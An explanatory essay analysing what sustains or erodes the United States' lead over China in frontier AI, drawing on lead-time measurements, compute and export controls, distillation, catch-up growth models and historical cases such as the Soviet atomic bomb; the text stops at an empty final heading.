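# What sustains or erodes a country's lead in AI: talent, openness and state industrial policy

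## What a national lead in AI means

A country leads in AI when its laboratories build the most capable systems before anyone else. The United States has held that position since at least 2023. Every model that topped the general capability index of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, came from an American developer, and by early 2026 the best Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months. People who study the subject disagree about what sustains the lead. Some point to chips, which the US government restricts by law. Others point to the foreign researchers in American laboratories, private investors, China's state support for its own industry, or the practice of publishing research that rivals can read for free.

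Three American companies build most of the frontier systems, meaning the most capable in existence at a given date: OpenAI with its GPT models, Anthropic with Claude, and Google DeepMind with Gemini. The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, a Hangzhou firm that was little known until it released its R1 model in January 2025; Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi series; Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing company, which makes Qwen; and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. Researchers from Tsinghua University started Z.ai in 2019 as Zhipu AI. Developers in both countries compete for chips that the American company Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures. Huawei supplies the main Chinese alternative. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, which is one reason Chinese developers still prefer Western chips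 when they can get them.

### Lead time

Lead time is the time between a leader reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching it. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The first Chinese model to score higher on Epoch's index appeared in May 2024, so the lead time for that level of capability was 14 months.

Most published figures give a backward-looking gap rather than a completed one. They measure how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's best model today. For example, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December, so the overall gap was six months. On hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, so the gap there was four months.

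A forward-looking gap is a forecast of how long the follower will need to match what the leader has now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated both forward- and backward-looking gaps after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. On the backward-looking measure, K3 fell between two OpenAI models that were roughly four and five months old. On the forward-looking measure, the model to match was Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April. Extending the Chinese trend line put the match in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview appeared and nearly eight after K3 did. The two measures differ because a big jump by the leader immediately lengthens the forward-looking gap but doesn't affect the backward-looking one until the follower gets close.

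Lead times measured between release dates also leave out anything a laboratory has built but not released. For example, Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February, six weeks before the announcement.

### Scores, adoption, chips and papers

Press reports often express the lead as a difference in test scores, but a small difference can hide a long lag. When CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026, the model scored 97%, 96% and 96% on three sets of competition mathematics problems, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%, 96% and 99%. Both models scored too close to the maximum for these tests to separate them. On a test of rewriting software in a different programming language, which CAISI had kept private, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Across all five domains, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind.

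Reports often give a lead in AI both as a performance gap and as a time lag. In October 2026 the state-owned China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), gave the gap as around 3 percent, from Bloomberg Intelligence, and also as two to three months, from a Tsinghua University dean. Converting one figure into the other requires knowing how fast the frontier is moving. Epoch AI found that the top score on its index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. At the new pace, the leader gains as many points in a little over six months as it used to gain in a year, so if a follower stays ten points behind, its lag in months nearly halves.

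A single ranking is even weaker evidence. Axios, in *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), reported that K3 had "all but erased" the American lead, citing its rank in a test of building web pages. The same month, the British and American testing institutes, in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found that K3 was significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models.

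Leading in adoption is different from leading in capability. Over 30 days in September and October 2026, according to China Daily, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash handled about 85 trillion tokens (fragments of words) on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among models, and was the most-used model there. It was not the most capable, but developers with routine work may well prefer a cheap model to the best one. OpenRouter also gives a skewed view of the market, since most people who use Claude probably don't reach it through OpenRouter, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Ostrovsky (2026) in *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* that he would rather count revenue. In the same article, the policy researcher Lennart Heim lists several things that companies and governments might be racing towards,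 including putting AI to work in the economy, building robots and creating human-like general intelligence. A country could be ahead in one of these and behind in another.

A country's lead in inputs such as chips and research papers can be far larger than its lead in models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, yet this sevenfold advantage has produced a lead of only months in models. One explanation, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project's essay *Why America Wins*, is that model progress depends on the computing power inside a single project, and both countries spread theirs over many companies. The group estimated that OpenAI had 5 to 10% of the world's advanced computing power and DeepSeek barely 1%. The national total matters less for who builds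 the best model first than for how many copies of a model a country can run, and so for its economy. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) bases its case for a lasting American advantage on that total. China leads in research papers, with 41% of the top ones, while the United States produces more leading models, 50 against 30, according to Stanford University figures summarised by Caixin Global (2026). Readers in every country can use a published paper, so a count of papers is a poor guide to who will use the ideas first.

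### How laboratories build a frontier model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, computers run huge amounts of text through the model and adjust the numbers to improve its predictions. A later stage has the model attempt problems and rewards the attempts that succeed. Researchers choose the design, assemble the data and decide what to try next. All of this takes computing power, or compute. According to Epoch AI, most of a laboratory's spending on compute goes to experiments rather than the final training run, even at smaller Chinese firms such as Z.ai. A follower that knew a leader's finished recipe could skip some of those experiments, but it would still need its own training run, which might take three months.

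Researchers count training compute in arithmetic operations. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ of them, on Epoch AI's estimate. DeepSeek's R1, which came out 22 months later, took about 4 × 10²⁴, roughly a fifth as many, and scored higher on Epoch's index (139 against 126). Improvements in method that give the same capability for less compute go by the name of algorithmic progress. Multiplying the two together gives effective compute:

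effective compute = compute × gain from better methods

The leader's advantage is then a ratio:

(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) × (leader's methods ÷ follower's methods)

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute needs methods ten times as efficient as the leader's to catch up. If both sides adopt the same improvement, their relative efficiency doesn't change and the gap remains. Epoch AI therefore asks whether each catch-up strategy helps the follower more than it helps the leader.

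A model's owner decides who gets its weights, the parameters set by training. A closed model stays on computers the company owns or rents, and customers send it questions over the internet. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, which includes removing its safeguards, as Chris McGuire explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). An open-weight model can still be expensive to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a laptop, and the specialised chips it needs come almost entirely from American firms. A company that releases a model's weights also does not have to disclose its training data or failed experiments.

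Distillation means training one model on a stronger model's answers to questions, perhaps millions of them. Laboratories routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The leading American companies and the White House accuse Chinese firms of doing it with competitors' models on a massive scale. In DeepSeek's published experiments with its own R1, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's answers scored 94% on a mathematics test where R1 scored 97%. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained the same way scored only 34% on graduate-level science questions, compared with R1's 72%. Epoch AI guesses, with little confidence, that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs severalfold, but less than tenfold.

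Economists would call a competitor's distillation of a model a spillover, meaning knowledge that one organisation or country produces and others use without paying its full cost. Published papers and employees who change jobs also cause spillovers.

Governments affect a country's lead in AI mainly through industrial policy and export controls. Industrial policy is state action to steer investment towards chosen industries or technologies, through subsidies, cheap loans, tax breaks or public purchasing. China also uses government guidance funds, which are investment funds set up with state money to attract other capital into industries the state has picked. Export controls limit a rival's supplies by requiring sellers to obtain a licence, which the government can refuse, before sending certain goods or services abroad. The most relevant American controls date from October 2022 and cover advanced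 AI chips and the machines that make them. In January 2026 the Trump administration opened a route for Chinese companies to buy large numbers of Nvidia's H200 chips, though according to Ostrovsky, Chinese customs officials at first blocked the imports.

### Proximate and underlying causes

The usual explanation for the American lead is that American laboratories have more compute. The AI Futures Project thinks it "all comes down to" that, and Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter, calls access to chips the most important ingredient. Even if they are right, compute is only the immediate cause, and the Americans have more of it for several reasons. They had the capital to buy it, and they employed people whom investors were willing to back. The chip designers were American, the manufacturer in Taiwan depended on equipment from America and its allies, and Washington used that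 position to limit sales to China. A government can change these underlying causes.

People who agree that a shortage of compute holds Chinese laboratories back can disagree about what causes it. Brookings attributes the shortage to export controls combined with limited capital. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, had denied in 2024 that capital was a constraint for his company. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said; the problem was the ban on chips. If capital is short, Chinese firms would remain behind on compute even without controls, because they could not afford to match American orders. They would start buying as soon as the controls ended if Liang's position is typical, but he was speaking only for DeepSeek, and it may not be.

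The underlying causes also reinforce each other. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice what DeepSeek pays, even after Epoch AI adjusts for the cost of living, so capital helps attract talent, and a laboratory with good people and plenty of chips finds it easier to raise more capital. Each input may also be useless without the others. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *The Weakest Link* that an AI programme is only as strong as its scarcest input, whether compute, energy, data or talent. On that view, talent doesn't account for a fixed share of the lead, because another hundred researchers would help a laboratory with idle chips far more than one without chips.

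### The trouble with comparing two countries

The United States and China differ in their capital markets, immigration rules, universities, energy supply, industrial policy and access to chips, and the list could go on. Write the gap between them as a sum:

gap = *a* × (difference in compute) + *b* × (difference in talent) + *c* × (difference in capital) + …

Analysts can observe the gap and, roughly, the differences between two countries. They want to estimate the weights *a*, *b* and *c*, which measure how much each difference contributes to the gap. One pair of countries gives only one equation for these three unknowns, so infinitely many combinations of weights fit it. Chips or immigration could each be the main explanation for the same seven-month gap.

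Tracking the United States and China over several years gives limited evidence about what causes the gap between them, because many of their differences change together. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that the capability gap has held fairly steady because the overall compute gap has. But the capability gap could also have held steady if the compute gap had widened and distillation had made up the loss. It is also hard to separate the effect of a model's country from the effect of its openness, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed. As Epoch AI notes, the gap between the countries therefore looks much like the gap between open and closed models.

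A deeper difficulty is that a measured gap doesn't show how large the gap would be if conditions were different, which is what a claim about causes requires. Heim expects that the gap would be bigger without distillation, but nobody has observed that world. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) split Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built on domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through channels such as smuggled chips and distillation. If American laboratories slowed down, the derived part would shrink too, so today's gap would be a poor guide to the new one. Secrecy adds to the difficulty. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* observes that neither the two governments nor their companies have much reason to disclose their progress or constraints.

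Researchers try to get around this problem by comparing models or companies instead of countries. They use statistical decompositions of large numbers of models to estimate how much compute, shared methods and a company's private know-how each contribute to the models' scores. Case studies can compare companies in the same country. The AI Futures Project estimated that Google probably had the most compute of any American company, yet in July 2026 scaling01 found that Google's trend on one popular index was behind the Chinese trend. By October, Google's newest model was closer to the frontier than Google had been at any time since February, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. American law and capital markets cannot explain why Google trailed OpenAI and Anthropic, because all three companies operate under them.

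Career records that follow thousands of researchers from their degrees to their jobs show where talent goes, but not what a laboratory would have achieved without the researchers it hired. Tracing studies follow one method from its inventor to its imitators. For example, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Evaluations of state support compare companies that received money with similar ones that did not, and must account for officials picking companies that were likely to succeed anyway.

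The best evidence about cause comes from natural experiments, events outside the researchers' control that change one factor for some groups and not for others. If a war or a new law cuts one group of scientists off from foreign colleagues but spares a comparable group, the later difference in their work is a fair estimate of the effect of that contact. Such events are rare, and many of the best-studied ones are older than modern AI. Export controls are a poor natural experiment because they hit the whole Chinese industry at once, leaving no unaffected Chinese laboratories for comparison, and because the reasoning models that arrived two years later changed the value of compute for everybody.

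## Theories of how a technological lead is kept or lost

The best policy for keeping or closing a lead depends on what causes the lead. Easier immigration would do little for a country held back by a shortage of chips. Economists have studied a version of this problem since the 1960s by asking how quickly poorer countries adopt the methods of richer ones. Their models can be used to compare some of the proposed causes in months of lead.

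### Open societies

In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, Frey (2025) argues for open, competitive economies mainly because nobody knows in advance which new method will work. Planners can manage a standardised operation, but when the technology is uncertain they lack the local knowledge to pick the right approach, a point Frey takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. A country with many independent firms tries many approaches at once. Engineers who change jobs or start companies bring unwritten know-how with them, and antitrust law stops incumbents from shutting them out.

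Frey expects China to struggle at the frontier because the state now steers licences, credit and contracts to politically reliable conglomerates. Firms without strong connections, such as DeepSeek, tend to be the most innovative, but the law gives them little protection if officials turn against them. Frey also worries about the United States, where noncompete clauses keep employees from joining rivals and a few large companies have been buying stakes in promising AI start-ups.

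Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* describes the American formula as strong domestic institutions plus a steady inflow of skilled immigrants. In 2021, people on temporary visas earned 59% of American doctorates in computer science. The commentary takes DeepSeek, whose team studied entirely in China, as a sign that this formula is becoming less effective. It gives more weight to whether a society admires mathematical ability than to its visa rules.

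Open research poses a problem for this theory because rivals can read it too. One answer is that a country learns more from its own research than foreigners do. Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993), in *Leapfrogging in International Competition*, point out that people pass on much practical knowledge face to face, so improvements spread fastest among those who work near one another. A published paper might therefore help nearby laboratories more than those abroad.

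### State direction of capital

Xi Jinping told China's Politburo in April 2025 that the country should mobilise its national capabilities to "win superiority" in AI and concentrate on advanced chips and basic software, according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). The state would use tools including tax policy, public spending, government purchasing and education, but companies would still lead the innovation.

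The economic argument for state support is that private investors leave some worthwhile projects unfunded. A new chipmaker needs local toolmakers, and the toolmakers need a chipmaker to sell to, so neither may get started alone. Young firms often cannot borrow enough to build at an efficient size. Zilibotti, in *Growing and Slowing Down Like China*, accepts that state support can ease both problems in a country that is still catching up, even though protecting established firms keeps better ones out.

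China's industrial policy also leaves room for competition. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that Chinese subsidies often go to a whole sector, so firms must still compete for customers. This can be expensive, as in electric vehicles, where total profits fell by a third between 2017 and 2024. Investors also struggle to predict how long support will last, because about a third of supported industries get it for a single year and a quarter for more than a decade. This uncertainty raises the cost of capital for the firms the state wants to help.

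Frey accepts part of the case for the state. *Freedom and the Future*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes Frey's book as describing centralised management as "most advantageous for exploiting low-hanging technological fruit" and for catching up. Frey and Xi disagree about what works after the easy advances have been made.

### Compute

*Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, makes the fullest case for compute as the source of a lead. It estimates that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%. It assumes that China starts pooling its chips in 2026 until one national project holds 10% of the world total, while the leading American project has 15 to 20% without pooling. It therefore forecasts that China will stay three to six months behind through 2028. However, the leading Chinese models of 2026 still came from rival firms.

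China has four times America's population and produces twice as many PhDs in science and engineering, so it might make up for having fewer chips by developing better methods. The group doubts this for three reasons, one of which is that methods leak. Companies learn a lot by talking to a rival's models, reading its documentation and hiring its researchers. A government could try to stop the leaks by isolating researchers on a military base without phones, but many would quit.

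The group also thinks American methods are probably ahead. DeepSeek's R1 seemed to suggest otherwise, partly because early reports said it cost $6 million to train. The group cites a later estimate of $1.6 billion, though that figure seems to cover DeepSeek's hardware rather than one training run. The group adds that DeepSeek bought many of its chips just before export controls took effect, and that Western models released around the same time as R1 offered better performance for their price.

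Adding researchers also has a limited effect because they need compute to test their ideas. In the group's model of future progress, AI systems as good as the best human researchers multiply the pool of research talent by 1,000, but progress speeds up by a factor of only 25. The group argues that a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times "barely even registers" on that scale. OpenAI's budget supports this argument, with six times as much going to compute as to staff.

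The group's own numbers make talent look more important than that. Suppose research speed rises with the number of researchers raised to a fixed power. If 1,000 times as many researchers make research 25 times as fast, the power is about 0.47, and a fourfold talent advantage would make research 1.9 times as fast. This is an upper-end guess, because the group's AI researchers are also better than average, which would explain part of the 25-fold gain. But the group forecasts a compute lead of only 1.5 to 2 times, so a talent advantage of that size could matter.

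Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that American and allied companies built the lead in compute and export controls defend it, so the main policy task is to avoid squandering it. RAND gives a different reason for caring about chips, arguing that China can gather enough compute for one competitive model but not enough to run as many experiments, support as many laboratories or serve as many customers as the United States.

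### Diffusion

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks the attention paid to the frontier is misplaced. His *China's AI Implementation Gap* distinguishes innovation capacity, the ability to produce new advances, from diffusion capacity, the ability to spread them through the economy. Diffusion matters most for general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses in many industries and need further inventions in each of them. Electricity, for example, raised productivity only after manufacturers had reorganised their factories around it. Ding concludes from past industrial revolutions that the countries that rose were those that adopted such technologies widely, whether or not they had invented them.

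A country following this advice would train large numbers of ordinary engineers and connect universities with firms, whereas a country racing for breakthroughs would cultivate a small elite. Ding thinks China is weak in these areas. Its pool of people able to apply AI was less than half the size of America's, and in 2018 its firms used cloud computing at less than half the American rate. Censorship rules also made it harder to release language models to the public.

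Newer evidence on adoption, from three surveys collected by CSIS, is mixed. In a July 2024 survey, 83% of Chinese organisations used generative AI, compared with 65% of American ones. In a March 2025 survey, adoption was nearly equal, at 56% in Greater China and 57% in North America. In November 2025, Microsoft put use among working-age people at 15.4% in China and 26.3% in the United States. National comparisons are also becoming harder to interpret because American firms such as Airbnb run Chinese open-weight models.

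Ding's theory is compatible with the others because it concerns which country gains economic power from AI, and a country could gain that power while trailing at the frontier for years. Xi asked the Politburo for both a strong orientation towards applications and better chips.

### The Nelson–Phelps model

The standard model of catching up, from Nelson and Phelps's *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (1966), began with the observation that better-educated American farmers adopted profitable innovations earlier. They could judge from farm journals which innovations would be profitable, while less educated farmers sensibly waited to see how they worked for their neighbours.

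Call the frontier level of technology *T* and the follower's level *A*. The frontier grows at rate *g*, and the follower closes part of the gap at every moment:

d*A*/d*t* = φ(*T* − *A*)

Here φ is the speed of absorption. If φ is 0.81 and the frontier stands still, the follower closes 56% of the gap in a year. But the frontier keeps moving. A follower that is far behind has a lot to copy and grows fast, while one that is close has little to copy and slows down. Eventually it grows at exactly the frontier's rate, so that d*A*/d*t* = *gA*. Putting this into the equation gives *gA* = φ(*T* − *A*), and therefore:

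*T*/*A* = 1 + *g*/φ

The lag here is the backward-looking gap. Over a lag of *L* years the frontier grows by a factor of e^(*gL*), which must equal *T*/*A*. So:

*L* = (1/*g*) ln(1 + *g*/φ)

To see what this implies for AI, measure technology in effective compute and suppose, for illustration, that the frontier grows tenfold a year. Then *g* is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.30. A seven-month lag means that the leader is 3.8 times ahead, which implies a φ of about 0.81. Changing one number at a time gives these results:

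| Frontier growth per year | φ | Leader's level ÷ follower's | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 0.81 | 3.8 | 7 months |
| Tenfold | 0.41 | 6.7 | 10 months |
| Tenfold | 1.63 | 2.4 | 5 months |
| Threefold | 0.81 | 2.4 | 9 months |
| Hundredfold | 0.81 | 6.7 | 5 months |

Halving the speed of absorption adds only three months to the lag. To double the lag, the leader would have to cut absorption by about four-fifths. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, put the American lead at six to nine months and said it could have been a year to 18 months without distillation. With tenfold growth, that would mean distillation accounts for roughly four-fifths of everything Chinese laboratories absorb. This may be true, but it would leave only about a fifth for papers, hiring and open-weight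 models.

Faster growth at the frontier widens the capability ratio but shortens the lag in months. With hundredfold growth, the leader is 6.7 times ahead instead of 3.8, but the lag is five months instead of seven. A shorter lag may therefore mean only that the whole field has sped up. Nelson and Phelps also tried a simpler model with a fixed lag that depends only on education. They preferred the model above because people have more reason to adopt new methods when the gain is larger.

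Most proposed causes of a lead affect *g*, φ or both. The leader's talent, capital, compute and competition raise *g*. The follower's engineers, chips and state investment raise φ, as do open-weight models and distillation. Export controls lower φ, because a laboratory gets little from a method it lacks the chips to use. A researcher who moves from the follower to the leader raises *g* and lowers φ. Both changes widen the ratio, but they have opposite effects on the lag in months.

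Open research raises both *g* and φ. If it raises them in the same proportion, the ratio stays the same and the lag gets shorter. Ding's argument is closest to the original model, in which *A* is the technology producers use and *T* is the best technology known. For Ding, the φ that matters is the speed at which a country's own firms adopt AI, wherever it was invented.

The basic model leaves out the follower's own inventions. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2002) adds them as a separate growth rate, *h*, so the steady ratio becomes 1 + (*g* − *h*)/φ. A seven-month lag then fits both a country that invents nothing and absorbs at a rate (φ) of 0.81, and one that absorbs at 0.41 but whose own inventions give it half the frontier's growth rate. If the leader could close every channel, the first country would stop improving, while the second would still improve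 about threefold a year. The lag alone doesn't show which of these countries China resembles.

Their paper also has a version in which a follower can fall too far behind to use the frontier's methods, so that absorption weakens as the ratio grows:

growth of *A* = *h* + φ(1 − *A*/*T*)

With no inventions of its own and the same seven-month lag, the follower now needs a φ of 3.1. At half that value, it grows less than fivefold a year while the frontier grows tenfold, so the gap widens without limit. In the original model, halving φ added three months to the lag. Benhabib and Spiegel found that this second version better fitted productivity in 84 countries between 1960 and 1995. Of the 27 countries it classified as too poorly educated to keep up, 22 did fall further behind the United States. It is unknown whether AI has a comparable threshold, perhaps in compute, but people who hope that export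 controls will produce a growing lead are in effect assuming that it does.

### Distance from the frontier

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron observed in 1962 that a backward country has an advantage because it can copy what others spent years inventing. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026), in *Technology and Economic Development*, build a modern model on this idea and reach the same steady state as Nelson and Phelps. How far behind a country settles depends on its education, management, credit and institutions, and on how well frontier technology fits local needs. On this view a stable gap is normal, so a gap that stays at seven months would not be a sign that China is about to take the lead.

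The best policy may depend on the size of the gap. Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti (2006), in *Distance to Frontier, Selection, and Economic Growth*, model firms that both copy the frontier and innovate. Leaving out random variation, next year's technology is:

η × (frontier technology) + γ × (the country's own technology)

The imitation term, η, depends on how much firms invest, and the innovation term, γ, depends on how able their managers are. If a country keeps all its established managers, it gets large investments, including from incompetent managers. If it replaces the weak managers with young entrepreneurs, it gets better innovation but smaller firms, because young entrepreneurs can't borrow much and so run small projects.

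Suppose that keeping incumbent firms adds 0.03 to η, the contribution of adopting frontier technology, and that replacing the weak ones adds 0.05 to γ, the contribution of building on the country's own technology. The increase in γ is multiplied by the country's technology level as a share of the frontier, so it adds 0.015 at 30% of the frontier, 0.03 at 60% and 0.045 at 90%. Keeping the incumbents is therefore better below 60%, and replacing the weak ones is better above it. Countries below that point can benefit from investment subsidies and even from limits on competition, but those that keep these policies after passing it never fully catch up. The firms that gained from the policies have an incentive to bribe politicians to keep them.

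Zilibotti applied the theory to China in 2016, when its income per head was 27% of the American level. Many developing economies had slowed at 25 to 30%, although South Korea and Taiwan had not. He thought that China needed to move towards competition and that its 2008 stimulus had prolonged investment-led growth too long.

The theory's policy implications for Chinese AI are less clear. A seven-month lag sounds close to the frontier, which would favour competition, but in the tenfold example the follower has only 26% of the leader's effective compute, and the theory depends on that ratio. Building a frontier AI model also takes very large investment, so the theory's division between investing to copy and selecting people to innovate may not hold.

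### Leapfrogging

In the models of steady catch-up, a follower that relies on copying never overtakes the leader. Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon built a model to explain why leadership nevertheless passes from one country to another. In it, producers learn by doing and the knowledge stays within the country. While a technology improves gradually, the leader gets the most practice and its advantage grows. Then a new technology arrives that is better in the long run but at first worse than the old one is for experienced producers. The leader's firms pay high wages and see no profit in switching. Firms in the follower have lower wages and less experience to give up, so they adopt the new technology, learn, and eventually pass the leader.

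In the model by Brezis and colleagues, a lagging country overtakes the leader only if wages differ greatly between the two and a new technology looks unproductive to experts at first but eventually proves much better. Experience with the old technology must also be of little use in the new one. Chinese AI researchers do cost less, but the other conditions look doubtful for AI, because leading laboratories fund many experiments and a large stock of chips would probably help with most new methods. Under the model, a well-informed government in the leading country could use industrial policy to subsidise the new technology before any single firm would profit from adopting it.

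A country may be able to overtake the leader without a breakthrough from outside. *Leapfrogging cycles in international competition* (*Economic Theory*, 2015) presents a model in which leadership can alternate between two countries simply because knowledge flows between them efficiently enough.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Unlike cotton or steel, AI can help improve itself. Once AI systems do a large share of AI research, the laboratory with the best system improves fastest. A follower seven months behind may get an equally good system seven months later, but by then the leader has a better one. This is why the AI Futures Project thinks that small differences in chip enforcement around 2027 could decide who dominates afterwards. If this acceleration comes only in the 2030s, when China may have its own advanced chips, the group expects China to be in a strong position.

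RAND describes a slower kind of compounding through the wider economy. A country with more compute can run more AI workers, including in AI research, and the resulting growth can pay for more compute.

Nelson and Phelps's model gives some support to this argument, though a lead that compounds in capability may still shrink when measured in months. If the growth rate at the frontier rose fivefold from the tenfold-a-year case and φ stayed at 0.81, the leader's advantage would increase from 3.8 times to 15 times, but the lag would settle at under three months. To keep the lag at seven months, the leader would have to cut absorption by 98%, for example by keeping its best models private so that nobody could distil them. How much a three-month lead mattered would depend on what the leader could do with a system 15 times ahead.

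### What would count against each theory

If Frey is right, independent Chinese firms should keep producing more advances than politically favoured ones with similar compute, and a lasting fall in immigration should eventually shorten the American lead. DeepSeek's team, trained in China, is already evidence against the idea that a frontier laboratory needs people with American training, but the firm's independence fits Frey's argument. The case for state direction would be weaker if supported firms did no better than similar firms without support, or did better only while they were receiving money.

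If compute determines who leads in AI, laboratories with similar amounts of it should have similar models, whichever country they are in. Google trailed its two American rivals despite probably having more compute than either, which is evidence against the simplest version of the theory. The AI Futures Project expects a slight American lead in 2027 to shrink almost to nothing by 2030 if export controls are weakly enforced, and a strong lead to last to 2035 and beyond if they are strictly enforced. A Chinese laboratory that took a lasting lead with much less compute would refute the theory before those dates.

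Ding's theory is harder to test in the near term because AI's effect on national productivity might take four decades to appear, as he said in an interview for Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race* (2022). It would be evidence against the theory if a large gain came within a few years and was concentrated in the country with the best models rather than the one with the widest use. The leapfrogging theory would fail if China overtook the United States by doing more of what American laboratories already do, because leapfrogging requires a method that those laboratories had reason to neglect.

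The catch-up models can be tested against data sooner. Progress at the frontier sped up after April 2024. If the lag is fixed, the gap in months should have stayed the same. In Nelson and Phelps's preferred model, it should have shortened unless followers also began absorbing technology more slowly. If AI research has started to compound, the forward-looking gap should become and remain longer than the backward-looking one.

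## Historical cases: how long earlier leads lasted

In the early 1980s, American companies could expect rivals to know in detail how a new product worked within about a year. The economist Mansfield reached that figure in 1985 from data on 100 companies. Rivals also tended to hear about a decision to develop something new within 12 to 18 months, which could be well before the product went on sale.

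Copying a product takes more than knowing how it works. In 1981 Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner gathered figures on 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies. According to Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, on average a copy cost about 65% as much as the original and took about 70% as long. Nobody had yet copied 14 of the products, so the innovating companies estimated the figures for those.

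Copying costs varied widely around these averages. About one product in seven cost at least as much to copy as to invent, often because the innovator had worked on related products and gained experience that no patent disclosed. Patents gave limited protection. Rivals copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years, and a patent typically raised the cost of copying by only 11%.

The 70% figure counts from the day the imitator starts work, so it does not measure the innovator's lead. Suppose an innovator spends 36 months on a product and an imitator needs 25. If the imitator starts when the product goes on sale, the innovator leads by 25 months. If the imitator hears about the project 15 months in and starts at once, it finishes in month 40, and the lead is only four months. An early leak can matter more than cheap copying, but only if the imitator acts on it.

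### The atomic and hydrogen bombs

The Soviet Union took 49 months to match the American atomic bomb, despite having excellent early information about it. The United States tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. Historians now know of four Soviet spies inside the American project, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). The best known is the physicist Klaus Fuchs.

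Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet project, could not tell his scientists about the spying, so he suggested promising ideas in meetings and seminars, and they did the research themselves. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), summarising David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb, adds that Stalin and his ministers felt no urgency even when the first American test was close. A KGB officer attributed this to the doubts of Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief.

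After Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb and promised Kurchatov anything he asked for. Kurchatov followed the American route but took four years from that order to produce a bomb, while the Americans had taken about three from the founding of the Manhattan Project in August 1942. The Soviet Union was recovering from a devastating war and needed uranium, which its spies could not supply. According to the New York Review of Books, the Soviets obtained it from East Germany and Czechoslovakia, then found deposits in Central Asia and used prisoners to mine them.

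Spies saved Soviet scientists about two years in building an atomic bomb, by some estimates reported by the Federation of American Scientists. If so, espionage cut the American lead by a third, from about six years to four. The estimate is a guess about how the Soviet project would have gone without spies such as Klaus Fuchs.

American forecasts of when the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb were poor. One group of physicists came fairly close in 1946, when it predicted a Soviet bomb in about five years. But in 1948 Arthur Compton, a Nobel laureate who had directed part of the Manhattan Project, said he would not be surprised if the Soviets had no bomb before 1970, as Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* recounts. According to the historian Houghton, the consensus among American officials and scientists was that the earliest probable date was 1953, nearly four years after the Soviets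 actually tested their first bomb.

The United States led the Soviet Union in hydrogen bombs by either nine months or three years, depending on which Soviet test counts as the first of a hydrogen bomb. The United States tested a building-sized device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a bomb small enough for an aircraft to carry in August 1953, but it drew most of its energy from fission, as an atomic bomb does. It first tested a two-stage design like the American one in November 1955. American scientists found that design in 1951, a year after the arrest of the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs, so he could not have passed it on. The lead was nevertheless shorter than for the atomic bomb, probably because the Soviet Union by then had its own reactors, materials and experienced weapon designers.

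### Battleships and stealth fighters

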